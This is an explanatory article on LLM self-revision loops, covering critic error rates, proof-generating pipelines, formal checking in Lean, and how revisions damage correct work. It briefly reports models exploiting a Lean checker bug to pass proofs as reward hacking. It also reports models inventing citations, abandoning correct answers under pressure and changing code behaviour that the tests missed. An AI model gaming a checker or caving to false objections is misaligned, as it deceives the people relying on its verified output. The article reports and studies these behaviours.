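Most of the models in the original dispute answered without first reasoning at length. Among the newer ones that Liu and Meng tested, o3-mini gained 3.4 points from revision, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, o4-mini showed no change, and GPT-5 still lost accuracy. Reasoning models can avoid the steep losses that Huang and colleagues saw, but they don't reliably gain from a further review of their own work.

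The better a model's first drafts are, the harder it is for revision to raise accuracy. A model that answers 97% of problems correctly gains only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. The errors that survive its own checking are also likely to be hard for it to see. Tests on easy benchmarks can therefore make revision look useless for a model that might gain from it on research problems, where most first drafts are wrong.

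Newer models still struggle to judge their own answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but when it had to choose among its attempts, it chose a right one on only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. A loop that relies on the same judgment to decide which drafts to revise and which revisions to keep will lose some of the correct answers it generates.

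### How the critic's errors affect the rates

In a loop where the reviser changes only the drafts that the critic rejects, both rates depend on the critic. A repair requires the critic to catch the error and the reviser to fix it. A regression requires a false alarm on a right draft, followed by a revision that damages it. So if the critic's miss rate is *m* and its false-alarm rate is *f*,

$$r = (1-m)\,p, \qquad g = f\,b$$

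where *p* is the chance that the reviser fixes a wrong draft after the critic rejects it, and *b* is the chance that it spoils a right one.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested this accounting in a loop with outside reference values. The model got 22% of its claims about molecular formulas wrong. The system detected 82% of these errors and gave the model the reference value for each. The model then corrected 97% of the detected errors. If regressions are negligible, the remaining error rate should be 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The observed rate was 4%, and nearly all the remaining errors were ones the system hadn't detected.

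The formula also helps to compare the critics in Kong and colleagues' test on university-level proofs, where GPT-5.5 caught more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but raised many more false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviser fixes 60% of the errors that the critic explains correctly, fixes none of the others, and spoils 20% of the sound proofs that the critic rejects. At the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured, one round would then have these results:

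| Sound proofs before the round | After a round with GPT-5.5 as critic | After a round with Claude Opus 4.8 as critic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.9% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 91.5% |

The critic that finds more errors is better when most drafts are wrong. Once most are right, the critic with fewer false alarms is better, so a loop could reasonably switch to it as its drafts improve.

### Why harmful revisions are hard to filter out

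*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows why it is difficult to let a reviser change answers freely and then discard the harmful changes. When each question has one right answer, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, and only those changes do harm. So among changed answers, identifying the harmful revisions is the same task as identifying which first answers were right.

In one of Hu's examples, a model correctly explains that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It is then shown that three other models chose the opposite explanation, and it switches to theirs. To block this change, a filter would have to recognize that the original explanation was correct. If the model could do that reliably, it would have been unlikely to switch.

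In Hu's experiment, each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of how other models had supposedly voted against its answer, and answered again. The summary contained no arguments. Hu measured how well signals such as the model's stated confidence, or the probabilities it assigned to its answers, separated right first answers from wrong ones. Across six model families, the AUROC (0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation) ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Combining signals did not help, and a classifier given the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance.

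Hu also altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with correctness. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together.

One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on the starting accuracy. Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts (*r* = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (*g* = 0.05), and the filter blocks 95% of harmful revisions but lets through only one repair in five. If 900 of 1,000 drafts start out right, revision without the filter repairs 30 and spoils 45, a net loss of 15. With the filter, it repairs 6 and spoils about 2, a net gain of about 4. If only 500 start out right, the filter reduces the net gain from 125 to about 29.

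The limit applies to a filter with no new information, and Hu advises adding some before the revision, for example from a reference source or an independent check. Independence matters because a panel that was unanimously wrong caused harmful revisions about 2.2 times as often as a mixed one. Several critics that repeat the same false objection could plausibly do similar damage.

The equivalence is also weaker for proofs. A reviser can rewrite a sound proof and leave it sound, so the correctness of the first version doesn't determine whether the revision did harm. The filter has to check the new version too, which isn't necessarily easier, since a critic may miss an error in a revision just as it may in a first draft.

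A model needs much the same ability to judge its own answers when deciding in advance which ones to revise. *The Calibration Floor* considers a loop that revises an answer only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The paper uses the starting accuracy and the two rates to calculate how well confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones for some threshold to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point.

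### When the rates don't stay constant

The limit *r*/(*r* + *g*) is a prediction that assumes the first-round rates also hold in later rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the rates in one round for eight models on eight datasets, and the predicted accuracies closely matched the actual ones over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. But their setup was much simpler than a loop with critiques and a memory of earlier drafts, because each model saw only its latest answer and received no outside feedback.

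Wrong drafts also differ in how hard they are to repair. Suppose half of them have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The repair rate falls from 30% in the first round to 17% of the remaining drafts in the second, because most of the easy ones have already been repaired, even though the reviser hasn't changed. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

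The critic can also get worse between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse over successive rounds at recognizing the right answers still in the loop. The loop fixed more answers than it broke overall, but this decline raises the regression rate in later rounds.

Finally, the rates at which revision repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones depend on the models, inputs and tasks. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions and asked it to solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, it repaired 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received solutions from Llama 3.2, it repaired 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate test on 357 working programs, revision broke 28, but it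 broke 100 when the reviser also received material written by another model. A designer who changes the critic, the prompt or the mix of problems therefore needs to measure both rates again.

### How far more rounds can go

A cap on rounds limits how long these changes can accumulate, but choosing the cap requires knowing whether later rounds still help. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, studied this with feedback that was always complete and correct. They asked 19 models to write text that met exact requirements, such as a word count, certain words in certain positions or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, a program reported every requirement the text still violated. The loop stopped at the first fully correct draft or after eight revisions, so a correct draft was never revised.

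Average success across the three task types ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of texts that succeeded within each round cap. In the exact-length tasks, the text also had to keep certain words or phrases. The lexical tasks required particular words, often in particular places.

| Model and task | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
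|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exact length | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, exact length | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact length | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, exact length | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, lexical | 51.3% | 56.0% | 60.4% | 70.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexical | 33.3% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 48.1% | 50.8% |

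No single limit on the number of rounds suits all of these loops. Stopping after four revisions would leave Llama 3.1 8B almost 23 points lower on exact length but less than 3 points lower on the lexical tasks, and it would barely lower Qwen3 14B's scores.

The repair rate also rose over successive rounds for one model and fell for another. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 29% of its failed exact-length drafts in the first round and 75% of those left in the fourth, perhaps because each revision brought the text closer to the target. Qwen3 14B slowed down and reached 15.6% by the eighth round, compared with about 28% if it had kept up the pace of its first three.

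Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failures to 32 revisions to see whether they would eventually succeed. Only 12 did, and 10 of those came from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 113 were still wrong at the end, and 19 filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The 144 cases came from six small models and were not a random sample of failures, so they don't show how a frontier model would do with 32 revisions.

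In 79% to 90% of failed loops, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. On the exact-length tasks, repetition in the first four revisions predicted failure in the next four, even after Jiang and colleagues accounted for how far the text was from its target. A repeated draft is therefore an easily detected sign that further revision of the same kind is unlikely to work.

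Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation helped the models stop repeating themselves, but they usually still failed the task. Among exact-length cases where Llama 3.1 8B was stuck, deletion raised the share that produced a new draft at the next step by 42 points, but raised the share that eventually succeeded by only 11 points, to 21.7%. Changing the reviser made a much larger difference. Starting from the same first drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the exact-length requirements within eight revisions in 84.6% of cases, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3 14B. Counting words is far simpler than repairing a proof, but if a reviser can fail this often with perfect feedback, improving the critic alone may not fix a stalled loop.

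## How do complete loops perform on hard mathematical problems?

Mathematicians have judged the output of complete loops on Olympiad and research problems, where most first drafts fail. The results are mixed. One loop solved research problems that its underlying model failed to solve in a single attempt. A more expensive system built on the same model solved only problems that the single attempt had solved.

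### The 2025 Olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One model fills every role. It writes a solution, then reviews and improves it in a second call, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its reasoning budget on the first attempt. The critic then checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report, under a prompt that forbids it to fix anything.

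The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference, such as the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but is not fully justified. After a critical error, the critic skips the steps that depend on it but still checks any independent part, such as a separate case. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks everything that follows. In the divisibility draft, the wrong count of multiples of 6 would be a critical error, and the unexplained subtraction in step 4 would at most be a gap.

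An optional model call reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken objections. The model then revises the solution, and the critic checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes all five checks, and rejects one if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When MathArena had the same models each write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. MathArena also ran the pipeline on a competition for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. Part of the gain may come from extra computing, since Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure in search of a correct solution and did not match the number of model calls between the two methods.

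They did not measure the critic's error rates either. In their experience it seldom missed a critical error, and a few more runs would very likely catch the rest. Extra runs help only if they miss different errors, and in tests by Nie and colleagues, adding votes from the same model eventually stopped helping. Requiring five passes also causes more false alarms. If each check independently rejected 10% of sound proofs, 41% of sound proofs would fail at least one check.

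*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses much more repetition. In its experiments, the first round produces 128 proofs, and the same model checks each distinct proof 64 times. The loop accepts a proof only if at least 60 of those checks produce a usable score and all the usable scores are full marks. If no proof has passed after eight rounds, it returns the highest-ranked one. Even with this much checking, its AI judges passed the two faulty proofs at the 2026 IMO.

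### ProofCouncil on unpublished research problems

ProofCouncil, the loop that Schmitt and colleagues built, uses GPT-5.5-Pro as both generator and critic, and only a fresh critic can give final approval. The generator can also query a "council" of three models from different companies, or have an agent with mathematical software test a claim. The generator used each kind of help in more than half of the rounds.

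*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how ProofCouncil and three other systems did on ten research problems. Mathematicians had already solved the problems, with proofs of at most eight pages, but had not published the solutions. The organizers ran every system themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

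| System | Main model | Problems passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5-Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Single query | GPT-5.5-Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5-Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because OpenAI's service kept failing. It passed six of the other nine at about $350 per problem, while the single query passed four at about $12 per problem. The two extra passes cost about $1,540 each. A difference of two problems is weak evidence, since each system ran only once. A user could send the single query about 30 times for the price of one ProofCouncil run, but the organizers did not test this.

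ProofCouncil cost little to run on easy problems. The four that the single query also solved cost $215 in total. The two that only ProofCouncil solved cost $1,025, and the three it failed to solve cost $1,945, or 61% of all spending. The most expensive problem, at $951, was one in metric geometry that no system came close to solving.

The loop's failures were also less misleading than the single query's. On the metric geometry problem, the single-query solution deduced the result from an invented theorem that was almost identical to the one to be proved, and attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author. ProofCouncil's solution made some progress and included a clear statement that the main result was not proved. Abouzaid and colleagues list wrong or unsupported citations in at least six of the ten single-query solutions, but in only two of ProofCouncil's nine.

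Calling a model many times doesn't guarantee an improvement over a single query. The UCLA system used the same main model as ProofCouncil and cost 50% more, yet it passed the same five problems as the single query. Technical faults corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its result is weak evidence about its design.

### What ProofCouncil's critics got right and wrong

The clearest evidence for fresh critics comes from a problem about von Neumann algebras, which are sets of operators used in quantum theory. The critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven versions of the proof, but each time a fresh critic rejected it. The referees later agreed that the final version needed major revisions. Both critics were the same model, so memory is the most likely explanation for the difference. If a fresh critic had a 50% chance of accepting each flawed version, independently of the others,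 it would have rejected all seven less than 1% of the time. But the versions were probably similar, so the verdicts may not have been independent, and this was only one problem.

ProofCouncil's critics accepted one wrong solution, to a problem in tropical geometry. The proof depended on a technical claim that it presented as known, citing two papers. One paper proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

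Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5-Pro the same solution again. It partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, and recommended only minor revisions. It changed its verdict to major revisions after it was given the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after it was given the referees' reports.

The critic made the opposite mistake on a probability problem. It rejected every version of the solution, but the referees judged the final one correct with minor revisions and called the mathematics novel. That solution settled the question for many values of a parameter but apparently left others open, so the critic may have objected that it was incomplete. If the system had withheld every proof its critics rejected, it would have lost one of its six successes.

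Before this test, Schmitt and colleagues had tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, for about $213 each. Researchers had assessed 21 of the results. Five were complete solutions, two were promising but not fully verified, eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but achieved little. In the other two, ProofCouncil had misread the problem and correctly solved an easier one. The critic is unlikely to catch a misreading because it tends to interpret the problem the same way the generator does. The team changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs, so these results come from more than one version of the system.

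Schmitt and colleagues also had GPT-5.5-Pro review the logs of these runs. Some problems took several rounds of feedback to solve, which suggests that the loop helped. But ProofCouncil often got stuck, repeatedly patching the same spot in a proof without getting closer to a solution. Running several independent attempts in parallel might help, but at a much higher cost.

### A second test with stronger models

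In October 2026 the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, while a single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The loop still solved two more problems and still cost about 50 times as much. This comparison isolates the loop's effect less well than the one before, because ProofCouncil's models included GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The loop also did better on citations, which referees found adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of the ten from GPT-6 Astra.

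Another system, MerLean, was built on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but solved four problems, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra solved alone. A badly matched set of checks and revisions can therefore make a system solve far fewer problems than its underlying model would alone. Humanize, which used the open model Kimi K3, solved none and cost about $2,000.

This time referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave 0 for no submission, so a wrong answer could lose points. *Siege*, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It solved three of the other five, so two of its submissions still failed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the results of this test and the earlier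 one into a single success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

### QED and its 17 accepted proofs

QED's designers began by listing ways that models fail at research proofs. Models cite theorems that don't exist, change the problem to an easier one, abandon a plan at the first difficulty, and explain routine steps at length while dismissing the hard ones with "clearly". The generator must therefore mark every original, nontrivial step and write it out in full.

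The critic sees the problem and the finished proof but none of the generator's reasoning. It first compares the proved claim with the original problem word for word, confirms that the proof answers every part, and looks up each citation to see whether the source contains the quoted theorem. It also checks that the smaller results together imply the main claim. The critic examines the argument line by line only if the proof passes these checks. A separate agent then reads the reports and decides whether to accept the proof or continue.

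QED solved five of the 18 research projects that experts supplied, at a cost of $50 to $1,000 each. The experts considered three of the results comparable to work in specialist journals. In runs with GPT-5.5 as the critic, QED produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts upheld all 17.

A perfect record in 17 trials still leaves considerable room for error. The largest flawed share *x* that is compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

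$$(1-x)^{17} = 0.05, \qquad x = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 16\%$$

If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were flawed, a run of 17 sound ones would still occur about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 17 proofs are independent, but QED solved only five projects, so some of the proofs probably concern the same or related problems. That would make the uncertainty greater than calculated.

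*QED* describes the result as a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this is the share of accepted proofs that were flawed. The critic's miss rate, the share of flawed proofs it accepted, must also have been very low if nearly all of the 197 rejected candidates were flawed, since even a 5% rate would have let about ten flawed proofs through. GPT-5.5 missed 27% of flawed proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues, but they had selected proofs that were hard to judge, while many of QED's candidates may have had obvious gaps.

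Nobody counted how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. If 17 were, QED rejected half of its sound proofs. A mathematician who only wants proofs worth reading might accept that, but in a loop every false alarm adds another round, in which the reviser could damage the sound proof.

QED also tries to avoid the endless patching that held ProofCouncil back. For harder problems, one agent writes a plan of intermediate claims and another writes the proof. When the critic rejects the proof, a third agent, called the regulator, decides what went wrong:

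| Diagnosis | What QED does next |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof has errors | Rewrites the proof under the same plan |
| The plan has gaps | Changes the plan, then writes a new proof |
| The whole approach is wrong | Starts again with a new plan |

Each option has a limit. For example, QED might allow three attempts at a proof before it must change the plan.

QED's designers tested the system with parts removed on two probability problems that the full version had solved. Without a separate plan, the generator kept switching strategies and never produced a complete proof. Without the marked steps, it worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. GPT-5.5 Pro also failed to produce a complete proof in ten single attempts, five on each problem. These tests suggest that planning matters as well as checking, but the designers chose the problems because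 QED had succeeded on them.

### When one objection should outweigh a majority

When reviewers vote, a majority can overrule the one that found a real error. *Stellar Colosseum*, Google's system for research mathematics, therefore rejects a proof if any review finds a concrete fatal defect, however many others approve. A general statement that the proof looks correct isn't enough to dismiss the objection. The system merges duplicate criticisms, keeps those that differ, and links each one to the section or claim it concerns.

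One mistaken objection could also make the system reject a sound proof, so the rule depends on how well the system distinguishes real defects from false ones. OSVerify uses a separate validator for this task.

Stellar Colosseum first compares several strategies, and starts writing a proof only when one is definite enough to divide into sections, each with a precise task. Models can then work on independent sections in parallel, and a reviewer checks each section before the system adds it to the proof. If a section fails, the system rewrites only that section. The final critic still reads the whole document, because sections that are sound on their own can use the same definition differently or rely on assumptions that earlier sections never established.

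If the final critic rejects the proof but the strategy still seems workable, the system revises the draft and can replace individual sections or change the outline. If the objection undermines the central idea, the system goes back to comparing strategies. Either way, it keeps the rejected draft, the critique and a record of failed approaches. A model also makes the choice between revising and returning to exploration, and the paper does not measure how often it chooses correctly.

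People have assessed this system less than they have assessed ProofCouncil or QED. It contributed to five published results, but these don't show how often it accepts a wrong proof. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from computer science papers, a model graded the proofs. That grader agreed with experts on more than 90% of the 100 proofs its developers used to tune it, so it may be less accurate on new proofs.

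By this grader's count, Stellar Colosseum solved 54.0% of the problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 30.3%. The developers then used Flash to criticize each of the 3.1 Pro proofs eight times. They kept the proof if at least five critiques judged it correct, and otherwise took the one from the Flash run. This raised the score to 71.0%, not far below the 77.3% that a perfect choice between the two proofs would have achieved. Each run solved some problems that the other didn't, so a fairly good critic could raise the score a lot just by choosing between finished proofs, without revising them.

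### When a program checks the proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can replace the model that checks the proof. The generator writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel rejects invalid arguments, however plausible, but it also rejects a sound idea with a missing detail, so a failed check doesn't show that the approach is wrong.

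The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. The divisibility example shows how easily the two can differ. Lean's usual way to write a range of 100 whole numbers starts at 0 and ends at 99. This range contains 17 multiples of 6, because 0 is one of them. If the generator uses this range by mistake, Lean will certify 17, the same count that was wrong for the numbers from 1 to 100.

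Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections. In 398 cases, a program could certify the defect, for example by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. The other warnings include false alarms, and the same defect can appear in several versions, so the total doesn't give an error rate.

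Some defects came from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Other translations dropped part of the problem, such as a linear algebra exercise that lost the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs. In another problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a generator could "prove" that theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

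The software around the kernel can fail too. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the normal way. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter checker that blocks several other shortcuts. A model trained to pass the checker will tend to find such loopholes, because using them earns the same reward as a real proof.

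Formal checking therefore leaves people with less to check, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten results that OpenAI released with Lean certificates. In OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted a few days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

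Schmitt and colleagues used Lean to check one of ProofCouncil's results, on problem 539 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In this problem, each number in a set of *n* positive integers is divided by its greatest common divisor with each number in the set, and the goal is to find how small the number of distinct results can be. Published work had placed this minimum between roughly $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$, and ProofCouncil proved that the exponent is 1/2. An AI agent translated the main parts of the proof into Lean, and the researchers checked by hand that the translation had the right meaning. The Lean certificate covers the exponent but not ProofCouncil's sharper upper bound, $n^{1/2}e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some constant *C*, which rests on the written proof that human experts verified.

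## How do revisions introduce new errors?

A revision can introduce errors into correct reasoning in several ways, all of which count towards the regression rate in the accuracy formula. The only original mistake in the divisibility draft is the count of 17 multiples of 6. A reviser might act on a false alarm and change the correct 33 multiples of 3 to 34. It might correct the 17 but miscopy the 50 as 51, in a step nobody had criticized. It might change the 17 to 16 in step 3 but then add the 16 instead of subtracting it. Or it might replace the whole argument to fix one number and make a new mistake in the replacement. Of these errors, a better critic would prevent only the change to 34, which came from a false alarm.

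### Acting on a false alarm

Some models will abandon a correct answer when told it is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the feedback raises accuracy only if fewer than about one in five answers were initially right. The model saw its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so a model that can see its full proof might keep its correct answers more often.

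Telling a model it made an error may do more harm than the objection itself. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compares critiques with and without a cue telling the model it had judged the problem incorrectly. Without the cue, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper's main test of such changes used only 20 right answers per model, so a true rate of 14% would still produce no changes about 5% of the time.

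No single wording seems safe for every model. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures how often ten models abandoned a correct answer after a wrong suggestion, and how often they accepted a correct one. In one comparison, naming a specific wrong option caused 15.4 points more failures than expressing doubt. In another, an appeal to authority did more harm than naming a specific wrong option, by 19.8 points.

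### Changing text that nobody criticized

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five of them to revise their own reports. Each question came with a list of points that a good report should cover, so the researchers could see which points a revision had damaged. When the feedback asked for one missing point, the agents added it over 90% of the time, but they also damaged 31% of the points that the first draft had covered at least partly. When the feedback asked only for format changes, they damaged 21%.

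In a report that covers 20 points, such a request would add about one point and damage about six, some only partially. A language model did the scoring, so some of the apparent losses may be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain most of them, because one agent damaged only 8.5% of the points when simply asked to reflect on the report and revise it.

The agents also undid their own repairs. Sonar Deep Research, an agent from Perplexity, made 90% of the requested additions in its first revision. After its third revision, only 66% of all the additions requested across the three rounds were in place, even though the agent could still see the earlier requests.

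Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. With OpenAI's agent, turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan reduced the damage from 29.6% to 16.1% of points, and giving the revision to a separate model reduced it to 10.7%. Neither remedy protected the citations. With the separate model, the share of cited claims that their sources supported still fell by 30 percentage points.

The damage also fell when one request covered several missing points, so an edit cap that only reduces the number of requested changes doesn't automatically protect the rest of the text. Another precaution is to limit how much text each revision produces. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that revises one section at a time instead of regenerating the whole report, but warns that an edit can still lose useful details.

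### What an edit and its reversal reveal

For most documents, nobody has a list of everything a revision should preserve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids the need for one by using pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, one instruction is to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next is to merge the files back into one, in date order. A model that makes no mistakes will reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so it can't recover lost details from an earlier conversation.

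A separate program for each type of document compares the result with the original. For a recipe, the program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalizes a change to 800 g. The benchmark covers 52 types of document, including computer code, crystal structures and sheet music. The main test applied ten pairs of edits in a row to each document. The table shows how closely the result matched the original for six of the 19 models, and how many runs included at least one pair of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

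| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The damage keeps accumulating, though more slowly over time. GPT-5.4 retained 71.5% of the content after 20 edits, but would have retained only 56% if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first pair of edits. In a longer test, it retained 58.7% after 100 edits.

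Most pairs of edits left a document almost intact, and a few large failures caused about 80% of the total loss behind these averages. A loop could therefore preserve a draft for several rounds and then ruin part of it in the next. Short tests can miss these sudden failures. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

Laban and colleagues separated deleted content from altered content by counting elements, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, before and after each pair of edits. They treated a fall in the count as deletion and the remaining loss as corruption. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept the elements but altered some of them wrongly. In a proof, wrong alterations would be harder to notice than deletions, because an argument with a changed exponent still looks complete, whereas a simple comparison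 of two versions can reveal a missing case.

The models damaged long documents more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 60% of those ten times as long. Edits that reorganized a whole document were harder than local ones. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

These figures don't measure the regression rate of a generator and critic loop. The instructions called for large transformations, whereas a critic usually asks for specific corrections. The method also can't show which edit in a pair caused the damage, and an incomplete first edit can score better because there is less to reverse. A language model that checked a sample found that 17% of the instructions had been only partly carried out.

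Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test with editing tools too simple to represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with checks between steps. It reports an average loss below 1% for Python programs. Written reasoning is more like the natural-language documents, on which the models generally did worse.

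### Rewriting a passage to fix one line

Models may preserve what a Python program does, but they often rewrite much more of it than a repair requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this by creating bugs whose smallest repair they knew. They took 400 correct functions, changed one or two small details in each, such as a comparison sign, and kept a function only if it then failed its tests. The smallest repair simply reverses the change. If *C* is the corrupted function, *G* the original and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit is

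$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C)$$

where *d* is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 30 tokens has a distance of 0.30, so its excess is 0.29.

Among repairs that passed the tests, excess editing averaged 0.195, or about a fifth of the function, across 50 configurations of frontier models. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 where changing one line was enough, and both versions passed all five tests. An annotator examined 100 large repairs. Of those that could be clearly classified, 82% contained unnecessary changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

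Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 of the largest repairs that passed the tests. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again instead of correcting the existing solution. In 35%, the repair changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests missed. The equivalent in a proof would be an unacknowledged change to the claim, such as an added assumption.

Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 configurations. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller edits did not make the repairs less correct. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess.

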